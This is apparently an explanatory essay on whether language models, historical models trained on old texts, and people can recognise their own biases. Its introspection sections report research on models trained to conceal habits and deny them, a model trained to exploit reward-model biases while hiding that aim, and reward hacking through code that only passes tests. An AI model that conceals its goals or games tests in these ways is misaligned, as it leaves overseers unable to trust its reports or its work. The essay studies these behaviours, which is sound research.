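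Even for single decisions, the evidence of self-knowledge is mixed. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, trained two 8-billion-weight models to predict whether changing a prompt would alter their own responses. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did after training on the same examples. Mayne and colleagues found a small advantage for self-explanations, and their tests included much larger models, so both results could be correct.

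### Training models to describe their habits

Models have done better at describing habits that researchers recently gave them. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), models fine-tuned to make risky choices described themselves as risk-seeking. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites a model that, after being fine-tuned on insecure code, could state that the code it wrote was insecure. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026), Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff made versions of GPT-4.1 harmful by fine-tuning them. Those versions gave themselves higher ratings for harmfulness than the original model or the versions repaired by further training gave themselves.

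Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, tried to make such reports more reliable. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that developers can attach to a model. The researchers began with one model, in most experiments Llama 3.3 70B, and fine-tuned hundreds of versions of it, each with a known habit. One version always recommended the cheapest house, for example, and another mentioned tidal pools whatever the subject. They then trained a single adapter to make every version describe its own habit, by minimising the average of

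−log p(y | x; M + Δ_i + A)

Here M is the original model's weights, Δ_i is the changes that produced habit i, and A is the adapter. The question x asks about unusual behaviour, and y is a correct description of the habit. Training changes only A. The same adapter has to work for every version of the model, so it can't just memorise one description and must use something that differs between versions. A further round of training rewarded accurate reports over invented ones.

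The adapter also worked on some models unlike those it was trained on. Across 56 models trained to hide a habit and deny it, an automated investigator using the adapter identified the habit 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next best tool.

One of their experiments is the closest measured parallel to a bias that someone grew up with. The researchers normally train the adapter on versions of a model that lacks a particular habit, and only afterwards apply it to a model that has the habit. In this experiment, they gave the original model the habit first, so every version used to train the adapter had it, but the correct descriptions mentioned only the habits added later. The adapter had no examples without the original habit for comparison, and its training rewarded reports that left that habit out.

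The researchers tested two habits this way: giving only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic, and answering impossible programming problems with code that merely produced the results needed to pass the tests, while presenting it as a complete solution. When the habits were introduced after the adapter was trained, the models reported them 22% and 26% of the time. When the habits were present throughout its training, the rates were 8% and 10%. Without the adapter, the models never reported them.

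So a habit that had always been there was harder, but not impossible, to report. Two habits are too few to show how large the difference usually is, and both came from fine-tuning, whereas a bias about nurses may be spread across all of pretraining. The researchers also warn that adapters often produce reports of habits the model doesn't have, especially when attached to the original model. The 0% figure comes from models without an adapter, so it doesn't show how often a model with an adapter would report these two habits without having them.

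*who does the confessing and will they confess to anything*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises the same worry. In its preliminary tests, writing the beginning of an adapter's answer made the adapter misreport almost every time. A simpler method, shifting the model's hidden states towards a particular persona, matched the adapter's detection rate.

Another experiment used a model trained to exploit the biases of a reward model, a program that scores answers during post-training in place of human raters. Its developers had taught it about the reward model's 52 biases, shown it how to exploit most of them and trained it to conceal its aim of getting high scores. Over 100 questions, the model disclosed 16 of the 52 behaviours with the adapter and 2 without it. It never disclosed the aim that connected them.

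### Missing knowledge or missing access

Models report their biases poorly, possibly because they lack knowledge of them or because they have that knowledge in a form that ordinary questions don't bring out.

Shenoy and colleagues favour the second explanation because very small adapters work surprisingly well. On a model with 14 billion parameters, a much simpler adapter attached to a single layer achieved 68.9% of the full adapter's performance. Such a small addition probably couldn't supply the knowledge itself, so the model must already have contained much of it. In further support, Plunkett (2025) found in *Self-Interpretability* that models fine-tuned to give particular weights to different factors in a decision could report those weights accurately, and that training made their reports more accurate.

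But all of this evidence comes from habits that researchers implanted, which may be unusually easy to find. Karvonen and colleagues tested three tools that read a model's hidden states and had helped investigators find implanted habits. None of them helped predict behaviour that arose naturally. In one such case, a model misdescribed a piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed two of its variables. The tools could detect both the variable names and the mistake, but they almost never indicated that the names caused the mistake.

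Blandfort and Pawar's results fit the first explanation better. If the models had known their own rates, seeing the exact questions should have made their answers more accurate than when they were asked about AI agents in general, but it didn't. In the evaluation of dangerous misuse, the models denied that they or any other named model would ever misbehave, while their answers about AI agents in general varied with the situation and were more accurate. So they did withhold something, but it seems to have been general knowledge about AI models. The researchers accept that they can't fully separate ignorance from deliberate misreporting.

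The answer probably depends on where the bias came from. There is good evidence that a model contains information it doesn't normally report about a narrow habit added by recent fine-tuning, but little evidence that it contains such information about the broad biases of pretraining. Fuentes and Mueller's expertise scores don't provide that evidence, because a model can contain a bias without containing information about it. A thermometer that reads two degrees too high has the error in its mechanism, but nothing in the mechanism indicates that the reading is wrong. Similarly, a model that underrates an applicant because of her sex processes only her application. The bias would show up in a comparison with an otherwise identical application from a man, which Arcuschin and colleagues had to construct.

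## What do models trained only on old texts show?

When a present-day model flags the assumption that nurses are women, it may only be repeating one of the many texts that criticise the assumption. Developers train a historical language model only on text written before a chosen date, so its training data contains none of the criticism that came later. This makes it the nearest thing to a learner that never left its own time. Modern readers can also see its biases easily, because they can judge its opinions by facts and moral standards that its training data mostly lacked.

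A modern model told to imitate the past is no substitute for one trained only on old texts. In *History LLMs*, Göttlich, Loibner and Voth argue that no prompt can fully remove what a model has learned about later events, just as a historian of the 1938 Munich Agreement can't forget that the Second World War followed. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) had GPT-4o continue passages from books published between 1905 and 1914. A program trained to date prose placed most of the results around the twenty-first century, and giving GPT-4o twenty examples of period writing helped no more than giving it one. A smaller GPT model fine-tuned on period passages fooled the program, but experts asked to pick the one authentic passage out of four chose the real one 56% of the time and the fine-tuned model's 30%.

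### How developers build them

In April 2026, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford released talkie, then the largest historical model they knew of (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). They trained it on English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court judgments published before 1931, the current cutoff for American copyright. They also trained a twin with the same design and the same amount of compute on text from the modern web, so differences between the two come from their training text. The twin did better on tests of knowledge, but about half of its lead disappeared when the researchers removed questions that would have made no sense in 1930.

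Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained TypewriterLM on text that stops just before the First World War. Göttlich, Voth and colleagues built Ranke-4B, a family of models with different cutoff dates, so researchers can compare models from different periods. Kocur (2026), in *Wieszcz-XIX*, trained three much smaller models on Polish text, mostly from newspapers and other periodicals.

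| Model | Weights | Training text | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | End of 1930 |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens | 1913 |
| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens | Several, from 1913 to 1946 |
| Wieszcz-XIX (largest) | 349 million | 6.7 billion tokens | 1918 |

To check that a cutoff holds, researchers measure how much later events and words surprise the model. The usual measure is bits per byte,

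−log₂ P / n

where P is the probability the model gives a piece of text and n is the text's length in bytes (one for each unaccented letter). Kocur's largest model averaged 0.886 on words from its own period and 3.947 on words from after 1918. At those rates, it would give an eight-letter period word a probability of about 1 in 140 and an eight-letter modern one about 1 in 3 billion. A modern Polish model, Bielik, scored 1.390 and 1.263, so it found the two sets about equally familiar.

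The Polish model made up accounts of unfamiliar events without expressing doubt. When Kocur gave it the start of a sentence about the fall of the Berlin Wall, it dated the event to 1896 and described a collapsing building that killed a crown prince. It dated Poland's entry into the European Union to 1669 and described it as a union between dynasties.

### What the models reproduce

Historical models repeat the prejudices of their sources. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) warns that the Classical Chinese model it introduces reproduces its sources' views on gender, ethnicity and social hierarchy. When Kocur gave two of the Polish models the phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", both continued it as a newspaper column. The smaller model described a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness, a stock figure of the period's antisemitism. The larger model wrote in the style of a population study and made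 up its figures, comparing 700,000 foreign Jews with 82,000 in the whole province.

That prompt named a topic on which the period's press was often hostile, so the result shows only that the model can produce the prejudice. Kocur so also gave the larger model 2,577 openings from documents that mentioned no national, ethnic or religious group, and 12.4% of its continuations mentioned one. Kocur read 32 of these and judged 3 prejudiced. That would be about 1% of all the continuations, but the sample is so small that the true rate could be several times higher or lower. Five modern language models also classified a set of these continuations by Kocur's written criterion, and the highest rate of prejudice was 6.3 times the lowest, which suggests that the prejudice is hard to measure even from a distance in time.

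Talkie's moral judgments also differ from a modern model's. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) turned twelve old survey questions into unfinished sentences, such as one about a married woman taking a paid job when her husband can support the household. They sampled 25 completions of each from talkie and from GPT-5.5. The two models mostly took opposite sides on ten of the twelve. Talkie called hitting a misbehaving child "justifiable" and marriage between people of different races "unsuccessful". The researchers had picked questions on which opinion has been divided, so the result doesn't measure how much the models differ on morality in general. GPT-5.5 also declined to take a side in 94 of 300 early attempts, after which the researchers forced it to choose.

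It is less clear whether talkie's verdicts matched the common views of its time. Eight of the questions came from Gallup polls first taken between 1936 and 1969, and on five of them talkie agreed with the majority in the oldest available poll. Random guessing would do at least that well 36% of the time. Opinion may have changed between 1930 and the polls, so the comparison can't show that talkie's verdicts differed from the views of its time either.

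In *Fine-Tuned LLMs are “Time Capsules” for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books*, Madhusudan, Morabito and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned modern models on 593 bestselling novels from 1950 to 2019, training separately on each decade's books. Each model then completed sentences such as "The CEO of the company I am interviewing for is". The share of completions in which the CEO was a woman rose from 8% for the 1950s to 22% for the 2010s.

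The rise was uneven, with figures of 8%, 4%, 8%, 4%, 12%, 12% and 22% for the seven decades. Each figure comes from 50 completions, so the overall change is from 4 women to 11, and chance would produce a gap that large nearly one time in ten. Madhusudan and colleagues conclude that the biases came mainly from the novels, not from the models' earlier training. But these models had already learned from modern text, and at least 59% of each decade's novels also appear in Books3, a collection that developers have used to train language models. The models are therefore more like people who left home and later reread its books than people who never left.

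### How the present gets in

A model trained from scratch on old texts can still pick up later knowledge through mistakes in its training data. Levine and colleagues show talkie naming Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and listing laws he signed, although in their text they attribute this slip to an earlier, smaller version. The full-sized model also has some knowledge of the United Nations and the division of Germany after the war. Such facts enter the data through misdated modern documents, or through introductions and footnotes that editors added to old books. Luo and colleagues removed library stamps, catalogue numbers and web addresses from their scans to keep out such later material.

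Kocur's account shows how much checking it takes to enforce a cutoff date. The library dates of the Polish documents were unreliable, so Kocur searched the text for words such as "Hitler", which turned up in 331 documents, and for signs of modern publishing. The search and other checks removed 3,733 documents, or 2.5% of the text. Ninety later texts still got through, including translations of Proust from the late 1930s. A modern book without modern words or dates would also get through.

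A leaked opinion matters more than a leaked fact about Roosevelt when testing whether a model can recognise bias. If a reprint of a Victorian travel book opens with a modern editor's apology for its racism, a model trained on it could repeat the apology and appear to have recognised the biases of its own period. Tests of surprise at later events wouldn't detect this, because the apology may not mention any.

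Post-training introduces modern influences more directly. Levine and colleagues used examples from etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides and encyclopaedias to teach talkie to converse. They then trained it towards the answers that Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged better, and finished with conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. Claude judged how well talkie followed instructions, not its morals, but the researchers accept that this training makes talkie's behaviour less true to its period. After this training, a smaller version wrote in numbered lists, like a web article. If the chat version of talkie condemned an opinion common in 1930, the condemnation might have come from Claude.

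Luo and colleagues designed TypewriterLM's post-training to avoid this. Each example answer could use only words from a particular passage written before 1914, plus a short list of function words such as "the" and "this". A program rejected any answer that broke the rule. Modern models still had some influence on which period sentences TypewriterLM learned to imitate, because they ranked and filtered the examples, and Claude wrote some of the questions.

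### Whose views the text preserves

A historical model learns from what people printed and libraries kept. *What Do Historical Language Models Model?*, a 2026 ICML paper, argues that such models represent surviving archives, skewed by literacy, genre and preservation, rather than the minds or populations of the past. Books from Harvard's library make up 97.7% of the training text for one historical model, TypewriterLM, and a single library in Kraków supplied about four fifths of the text for another, Kocur. In his talk *Vintage Large Language Models*, Owain Evans says that no corpus of old text can be completely free of the future, because what people store depends on what they care about.

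In *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, the historian Benjamin Breen reports signs of this selection in talkie. He asked 70 copies of the model for their profession, age and home. The answers overwhelmingly described men, often in London, with occupations such as physician, journalist and gentleman. He also asked 100 copies what year it was, and the median answer was about 1860. One answer to another question named Buchanan as president and Lincoln as his expected successor.

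Talkie is therefore not much like a person living in 1930. Its training text covers several generations, and their differences provide some of the variation that can expose a bias. The text probably includes more about how opinions changed over the nineteenth century than anyone alive in 1930 had read. Talkie resembles someone who never left home only in lacking a later perspective on the period.

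Old texts also include the period's own critics. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of historical knowledge built from 187 texts published between 1831 and 1930. One question concerns Thomas Macaulay, a British official often credited with bringing Western education to India. A British government report of 1882 credits him, but the Indian nationalist Baman Das Basu wrote in 1922 that Indians had founded the Hindu College long before Macaulay's famous memorandum. A model trained on text up to 1930 could have had both accounts in its training data.

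So a historical model may be able to produce a criticism of its period without applying it. Something similar happened in Yakura and colleagues' experiment, where volunteers often challenged talkie for endorsing equality in general while judging particular groups unequally. This evidence is informal, since it comes from one researcher's reading of the transcripts. A model could in principle detect this kind of contradiction without help, but in these conversations present-day people pointed it out.

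Talkie also has trouble telling one viewpoint of its period from another. Some questions in *Chronologic* call for an answer from a particular kind of writer. Underwood and colleagues counted how often a model gave an answer from a real text of that kind a higher probability than each of three to seven wrong answers. Guessing would succeed roughly 12% to 25% of the time. The base version of talkie succeeded 24.9% of the time, compared with 13.6% for its web-trained twin. Historical training helped, but the result doesn't show that talkie can reliably take the part of a suffragist or an Indian nationalist.

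### An experiment nobody has reported

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have asked a historical model which of its own period's views are mistaken. The closest is *ProgressGym*, a 2024 project that used 18 models and nine centuries of text to set several challenges, including anticipating moral progress. But a model could predict a change without recognising that the earlier view was mistaken, just as a writer in 1900 could expect women to get the vote and still think it a bad idea. The LessWrong post *token and taboo* tries a modern version of the question, with a prompt that tests whether today's models can identify taboos worth questioning, though nobody yet has the hindsight to judge their answers.

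We can judge a historical model's views with hindsight. A fair experiment would start with a list of opinions that were common in print at the time. The list would need sound opinions as well as mistaken ones, because otherwise a model that condemned everything would get full marks. It would also need some sound opinions that many writers of the time attacked, such as support for women's suffrage, to detect a model that only repeats the period's most common complaints.

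Factual errors would be the easiest to score. For example, early twentieth-century writers often blamed the disease beriberi on a fungus, when its cause is a poor diet. Moral opinions would need a separate score, because the people marking them would use present-day standards, which could have their own biases.

The researchers should first ask an open question that names no topic, because a question about women's wages gives away that women's wages are suspect. In the bias-finding experiments, models did best when someone already knew what to look for. The researchers should then present individual cases to see whether the model applies the criticisms it has made. The safest model to test would be a base model or a chat model that no modern model had judged.

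A model that fails to find the errors of its own period may simply be weak. Scanning errors alone make old text harder to learn from, and Levine and colleagues found that models learned only 30% as efficiently from raw scans as from versions typed by people. One check would be to ask the same model about an earlier period's mistakes. Talkie's training data presumably includes plenty of later criticism of eighteenth-century medicine. If Talkie could find the errors in that period's medicine but not in the medicine of the 1920s, lack of skill would be a poor explanation. Ranke-4B would allow the reverse comparison, in which models with cutoffs of 1913 and 1946 both judge the opinions of 1913.

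The most informative version of this experiment would remove a particular criticism from the training text and retrain the model to see whether it could arrive at the criticism without having read it. Kocur trained all three Polish models for about $104, so this would be cheap at that scale. But experiments on models that small may not settle the question, and removing every trace of a criticism would be at least as hard as removing all information from after a cutoff date.

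### What people learned from talking to talkie

Researchers have already used historical models to change what people think about the past. In their September 2026 experiment, Yakura and colleagues studied the "illusion of moral decline", people's tendency to believe that past generations were more moral than their own. Surveys taken over many decades give little support to that belief. The researchers randomly assigned 240 people in the United States and Britain to talk with either talkie or GPT-5.5. Participants also tried to predict the model's verdicts on four of the twelve contested questions and received feedback after each attempt. The median session lasted 22 minutes.

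Before and after, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much people today and people 100 years ago valued being kind, honest, nice and good. The researchers subtracted the rating of the past from the rating of the present, so a negative score means the participant saw a decline.

| Group | Score before | Score after | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talked with talkie (121 people) | −0.80 | 0.07 | 0.87 |
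| Talked with GPT-5.5 (119 people) | −0.61 | −0.54 | 0.08 |

The difference between the two changes was 0.79 points (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 1.15), or 0.56 standard deviations, which is usually considered a medium effect. It arose because Talkie's group lowered its rating of people 100 years ago from 5.49 to 4.66 and left its rating of people today about the same.

Yakura and colleagues caution that they measured the effect only minutes after one conversation and don't know whether it lasts. The two models also differed in size, ability and style, and the participants who used talkie knew they were talking to a model of the past. Talkie's web-trained twin would have made a closer comparison. Participants often asked about women, race and sexuality, where old and new attitudes differ most, and this may have affected their ratings of kindness and honesty. A conversation with talkie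 also doesn't show what people in 1930 believed.

Participants who had talked with talkie agreed more strongly than the others that the conversation had changed how they saw the past and the present. The two groups did not differ significantly on whether the conversation had made them reconsider their own values.

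## Do people see the biases of their upbringing only after leaving?

The comparison with leaving home assumes that people can't see the biases of the place where they grew up while they live there, and that moving away reveals them. No study appears to have tested both assumptions directly. A direct test would send some people away at random and compare what they noticed about home with what those who stayed noticed. But psychologists have measured how people judge their own biases, and economists and political scientists have given people news that their usual sources left out. Researchers have also studied people who moved abroad, lived with someone from another group or went to university.

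### Other people's biases and one's own

In *The Bias Blind Spot*, Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002) gave Stanford students descriptions of eight biases, without using the word "bias". One was taking credit for success but blaming circumstances for failure. The students rated how strongly they and other people showed each tendency, from 1 (not at all) to 9 (strongly). One class of 24 compared themselves with the average American. The next year's class of 30 compared themselves with their classmates, and also rated three shortcomings that people usually notice in themselves eventually: procrastination, fear of public speaking and underestimating how long a task will take.

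| Comparison | What the students rated | Own rating | Rating of others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average American | Eight biases | 5.31 | 6.75 |
| Average classmate | Eight biases | 5.05 | 5.85 |
| Average classmate | Three noticeable shortcomings | 5.68 | 5.05 |

The difference in the last row is not statistically significant, so the students saw themselves as no better than their classmates at things like meeting deadlines. They claimed an advantage only for biases that are hard to notice. A survey of 76 travellers at San Francisco's airport found the same pattern. But the hard-to-notice biases also tended to be more embarrassing, so pride may explain part of the result.

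The students admitted to some bias, rating themselves slightly above "somewhat" on the scale. The averages don't show which students were wrong, because some people really are less biased than others. In another of the studies, 79 of 91 students rated themselves better than the average Stanford student on qualities such as dependability and selfishness. They then read that 70% to 80% of people do this. Even after reading this, only 19 of the 79 (24%) said objective measures would rate them less favourably than they had rated themselves. Most thought they had been accurate, and 13% thought they had been too modest. Some of them may have been right.

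The students in the first survey also rated one of their parents and judged the parent less prone to each of the eight biases than the average American. People may therefore extend the blind spot to the family they grew up in, although the parents of Stanford students could actually be less biased than the average American.

The usual explanation is that people use different evidence to judge bias in themselves and in others. They judge others by behaviour and circumstances, and suspect bias when someone's opinion suits that person's interests. To judge themselves, they search their own thoughts for an unfair motive. Most biases don't show up in conscious thought, so people find nothing and conclude that they were fair. Psychologists call this misplaced trust in looking inward the introspection illusion.

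Ehrlinger, Gilovich and Ross (2005), in *Peering Into the Bias Blind Spot*, found signs that people notice bias in others more readily than in themselves. They asked Cornell students to judge predictions about the future, such as living past 80. The students saw more bias in someone else's predictions the further those were from what they would expect of a typical student (a correlation of 0.45). For their own predictions the correlation was −0.01, so students with wildly hopeful predictions were no more likely than the others to suspect themselves of wishful thinking.

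Another of their studies is more relevant to the biases of an upbringing. Soon after violence broke out between Israelis and Palestinians in October 2000, the researchers approached 68 people at campus events about the conflict. They asked Jewish, Arab and Muslim participants whether a person's ethnic or religious background gave them an illuminating or a biased view of the conflict. Some answered about themselves and others about someone on the opposite side. Each side thought the other side's background was more biasing than the other side itself thought it was. Arab and Muslim participants thought their own background gave them insight, while Jewish participants thought theirs neither gave them insight nor biased them.

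Students who played sport for the university and those who played for fun disagreed in the same way about which group's status would distort its opinion on access to a weights room. So the pattern doesn't depend on childhood, and seems to apply to any group a person belongs to. The study didn't test whose opinions were distorted, and someone who grew up close to a conflict may well know things that outsiders don't.

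Intelligence doesn't seem to help people see their own biases. In *Cognitive Sophistication Does Not Attenuate the Bias Blind Spot* (2012), West, Meserve and Stanovich found that students with higher cognitive ability had blind spots at least as large as those of other students. Students without the blind spot were no better at avoiding the biases, so people can admit to bias in general without being able to catch it.

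It is unclear how much these surveys reveal about self-knowledge. *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* (2022) tested several explanations and found most support for one based on how participants interpret the survey questions. For example, if a researcher asks about you and then about other people, you may assume that the answers should differ. This assumption can't be the whole explanation, because in Ehrlinger and colleagues' studies each participant judged either themselves or someone else, but not both. Still, the surveys show a tendency to see less bias in oneself than in others, not an inability to see one's own. Language models similarly gave lower estimates of their own harmful behaviour than of other AI systems', but the cause may be different.

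### Evidence that never arrives

A home can also mislead people by leaving things out. If a town's newspaper reports every crime by outsiders and few by locals, a reader with no unfair motive can form a false impression from true stories. To correct that impression, the reader would have to allow for the stories the paper didn't print.

*What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020) tested whether people make this kind of correction when they know exactly what is missing and why. A computer drew six numbers at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants earned money for estimating their average. They saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them the other numbers on the side they had guessed, adding numbers from the other side only if it needed them to show at least three.

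In one round, the first number was 150, so most participants guessed "above". The computer then showed 110, 150 and 110 and hid two numbers. The four visible numbers average 130. But the hidden numbers must be below 100, because the computer would otherwise have shown them, so each is 50, 70 or 90, or 70 on average. The best estimate is therefore

(150 + 110 + 150 + 110 + 70 + 70) / 6 = 110

The participants' average answer was 119.4, about halfway between the correct estimate and the one that ignores the hidden numbers. A control group that saw the number 70 in place of each hidden number averaged 109.8, so the arithmetic did not cause the error.

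Across three versions of the experiment, about a third of the 224 participants generally came close to the correct method, while 51 ignored the hidden numbers entirely. In one version, participants learned the true average after each of the early rounds, but this didn't improve their later answers. An on-screen reminder of the numbers they couldn't see reduced the neglect by about half, so many participants evidently could make the correction but didn't think of it.

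*Everyday Econometricians* (Barron, Huck and Jehiel, 2024) also found strong evidence of this neglect in an investment game where people learned from other people's results. Neither experiment involved beliefs people grew up with. Correcting for selection should be harder outside the laboratory, because few people know how their family or newspaper selects what they hear. But the effect of Enke's reminder suggests that some people might correct for a one-sided upbringing without leaving, if something made them think about what it had left out.

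### New information without a new home

*The Impact of Media Censorship* (Chen and Yang, 2019) reports an experiment on what happens when people stay where they are but see what their usual sources omit. The experiment began in late 2015 with university students in Beijing who did not already use software to get round China's internet censorship. Chen and Yang randomly assigned them to four groups.

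| Group | Students | Free access to the uncensored internet | Encouragement to read foreign news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 185 | No | No |
| Encouragement only | 328 | No | Yes |
| Access only | 313 | Yes | No |
| Access and encouragement | 650 | Yes | Yes |

Eighteen months of access changed very little by itself. Nearly half of the access-only group never activated the software, and the rest spent almost no time on blocked news sites.

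The encouragement lasted four months. For the first two, students received newsletters that described foreign news sites and how their coverage of sensitive events often differed from that of Chinese media. The newsletters did little to change what students read. In the next two months, students could earn $2.50 in each of four quizzes by finding answers on the front page of the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*. Students with access began reading the site and continued after the payments ended. They spent only 3.4 minutes a week more on it than the access-only group, but much more when a big censored story broke.

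By the end, students with access and encouragement answered on average 0.9 more questions correctly than the control group, out of seven about recent censored events. They also rated their trust in the central government 1.58 points lower on a scale from 0 to 10. About a quarter of participants had dropped out by then, but the drop-out rate did not differ between the groups.

These students were already aware of the bias in their news. Before the experiment, fewer than 1% said they didn't know that China censored the internet, though they disagreed about how much this affected domestic news. After reading foreign news, they were more likely to believe that the domestic media were heavily censored. Chen and Yang think the students had underestimated how much they would learn from foreign outlets, although they can't rule out other explanations, such as habit. The encouragement-only group received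 the same messages about foreign news but could not visit the sites, and its beliefs about the media stayed the same as the control group's. The students therefore had to read the foreign news themselves, rather than just be told how it differed, before they changed their opinion of their own media.

In the United States, the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla ran a similar experiment with viewers of Fox News, a conservative television channel. According to CJR's *On media diets, partisan filtering, and getting uncomfortable* (2022), they recruited about 800 people who watched a lot of Fox and hardly any CNN, a rival channel with a more liberal audience. For four weeks in September 2020, shortly before a presidential election, they paid more than 300 of these viewers $15 an hour to watch CNN instead, and quizzed them on what they had seen.

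The Washington Examiner's *All the news that partisans want to watch* reports that the viewers who switched became 6 percentage points more likely than the others to believe that foreign countries had handled Covid-19 better than the United States, and 7 points more likely to support voting by mail. They also became somewhat more critical of Donald Trump, though they remained largely Republican.

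Broockman and Kalla attribute such changes to "partisan coverage filtering", which Picot, in *Priority Theme Spotlight*, an interview with them, describes as networks choosing what to report according to whether it helps their side. Some viewers seem to have noticed the filtering. PolitiFact reports that those who switched became more aware of how a channel sets its agenda. They also became less likely to agree that if Trump did something bad, Fox would discuss it. That judgement is about the source itself, so it is better evidence of recognising a bias than a new opinion on postal voting.

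When the payments stopped, the Fox viewers largely returned to their old habits, and a follow-up survey about two months later found that most of the differences had faded. The Beijing students' new habits lasted longer, perhaps because foreign news gave them something they couldn't easily get before, whereas the Fox viewers could have watched CNN at any time.

### Why comparing leavers with stayers misleads

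Neither experiment required anyone to move. People who do move usually choose to, so it is hard to tell what moving did to them. Suppose a town has 100 young people, 30 of whom already doubt its prejudices. Twenty of the doubters leave, along with 10 of the other 70. Two thirds of those who left are then doubters, compared with one in seven of those who stayed, even if nobody has changed their mind. A survey taken afterwards would seem to show that leaving made people doubt the town's prejudices.

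Chen and Yang's experiment included an example of this problem. Another 331 students were already paying for software to get round the censorship when the study began. They came from richer and better-connected families than the other students and valued foreign news more highly. Comparing them with everyone else would have mixed up the effects of foreign news with the reasons these students sought it out.

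In *The Shortest Path to Oneself Leads around the World* (2018), Adam, Obodaru and colleagues report six studies with 1,874 participants. People who had lived abroad had greater "self-concept clarity", meaning a clearer and more consistent idea of who they were. The researchers traced this to people asking whether parts of their identity were truly their own or only reflected the culture they grew up in. The length of time abroad made a difference, but the number of countries did not.

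That habit is close to what the comparison with leaving home requires, because it involves noticing the influence of an upbringing. But someone can decide that a value came from their culture without considering it a bias, or can confidently misjudge where it came from. One of the measures compared people's descriptions of themselves with how others saw them, which tests accuracy better than confidence alone does. People who are good at this kind of reflection may also adapt better and stay longer, which would be a simpler explanation for the finding about length of stay.

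The psychologist Thomas Pettigrew argued that people can gain the same distance from their own group through contact with others, which he called "deprovincialisation" in a 1997 paper. In his account, someone with friends from another group learns that their own group's customs are one way of living among several and stops treating them as the standard. He analysed 1988 surveys of 3,806 people in France, Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany, and found that those with friends from minority groups were less prejudiced, including towards groups their friends didn't belong to. Prejudiced people also avoid such friendships. Pettigrew's statistical model suggested that this avoidance explained less of the link than the effect of friendship on prejudice did, but separating the two effects requires assumptions that the surveys can't confirm.

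University housing provides a stronger test, because some universities assign roommates at random. In *Empathy or Antipathy?* (2006), Boisjoly, Duncan and colleagues studied white students at a large American state university. Those who had a Black roommate in their first year were later more likely to support affirmative action and to say that a diverse student body is essential to a good education. They also reported being more comfortable with members of minority groups. Few white students had Black roommates, and the researchers warn that the sample is too small to be conclusive. The researchers measured the students' attitudes, but not whether the students thought their earlier attitudes had been prejudiced.

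Pakistan once used a lottery to choose who could go on the Hajj, the Muslim pilgrimage to Mecca, and Clingingsmith, Khwaja and Kremer compared winners with losers in *Estimating the Impact of the Hajj* (2009). All of them had wanted to go, so their motives can't explain the differences. Those who went became more accepting of other ethnic groups, sects and religions, and of education and jobs for women. They also took less part in local customs such as wearing amulets, and more in practices that Muslims share worldwide, such as fasting. The researchers think these changes came from meeting pilgrims from other countries.

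This is probably the best evidence that a journey can weaken people's attachment to local customs. But the pilgrims moved from the customs of their own region towards those of a larger community, not to a neutral position, so whether the journey corrected a bias depends on the standard used to judge it.

### Schools and universities

A school can itself be a source of bias, although education is sometimes described as a way of leaving home intellectually. China's provinces introduced new textbooks in different years between 2004 and 2010, and government documents set out the political attitudes the books were meant to encourage. In *Curriculum and Ideology* (2017), Cantoni, Chen and colleagues compared Peking University students who had studied the new textbooks with those who had studied the old ones. The staggered introduction allowed them to separate the textbooks' effect from differences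 between provinces and between age groups.

The new textbooks gave students a more favourable opinion of China's government and made them more sceptical of free markets. By the time they answered the survey, these students were at one of the country's most selective universities, and many had moved there from distant provinces. Yet the textbooks still affected their views. Chen and Yang, who studied similar students, calculated how often exposure persuaded people to adopt an attitude they did not already hold. The median rate for uncensored news was 44.8%, which they say is higher than the rate for the textbooks. So later information can have a stronger effect than a school curriculum, though most students in their experiment sought it out only after someone paid them to begin.

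Graduates in many countries hold more liberal views than non-graduates on issues like immigration and race, which could mean that university changes people or that it attracts people who already hold those views. Elizabeth Simon addressed this in *Demystifying the Link between Higher Education and Liberal Values* (2022) by comparing British siblings. Siblings share much of their upbringing, so a difference between one who went to university and one who didn't is less likely to come from their home. Comparing siblings reduced the apparent effect of university on cultural attitudes by at least 70%. The remaining effect was small and not always in the liberal direction.

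Siblings still differ in ways that affect both their education and their opinions, and a graduate may influence a brother or sister who stayed at home, which would hide some of the effect. In *Does University Make You More Liberal?* (2022), Ralph Scott instead followed people born in Britain in 1970 and compared each person's views before and after they took a degree. Graduating reduced racial prejudice and authoritarian attitudes, but moved people to the right on economic questions. The two studies found effects of different sizes, but neither supports the idea that most of the difference between graduates and other people comes from what graduates learned at university about the biases of their upbringing.

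### Exchanging one slant for another

Most of these studies measure whether people changed their views, which can happen without their recognising a bias. Someone who moves from a conservative town to a liberal city may have held the town's opinions because nearly everyone there did, and then adopt the city's for the same reason. To tell whether people have recognised a bias or only replaced one set of opinions with another, researchers need to know whether the new views are more accurate, or whether the person has become better at detecting bias in general.

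Chen and Yang collected some evidence about accuracy in April 2017, when they asked students to forecast several economic figures and paid them for coming close, so the students had a reason to say what they really expected. Those who had read foreign news predicted that China's economy would grow by 5.92% that year, while the others predicted about 6.8%. The official figure was 6.9%. The foreign-news readers expected the Shanghai stock index to end the year at 3,046, compared with about 3,363 for the others, and it closed at 3,307. They were also more optimistic than the others about American growth, and further from the actual result.

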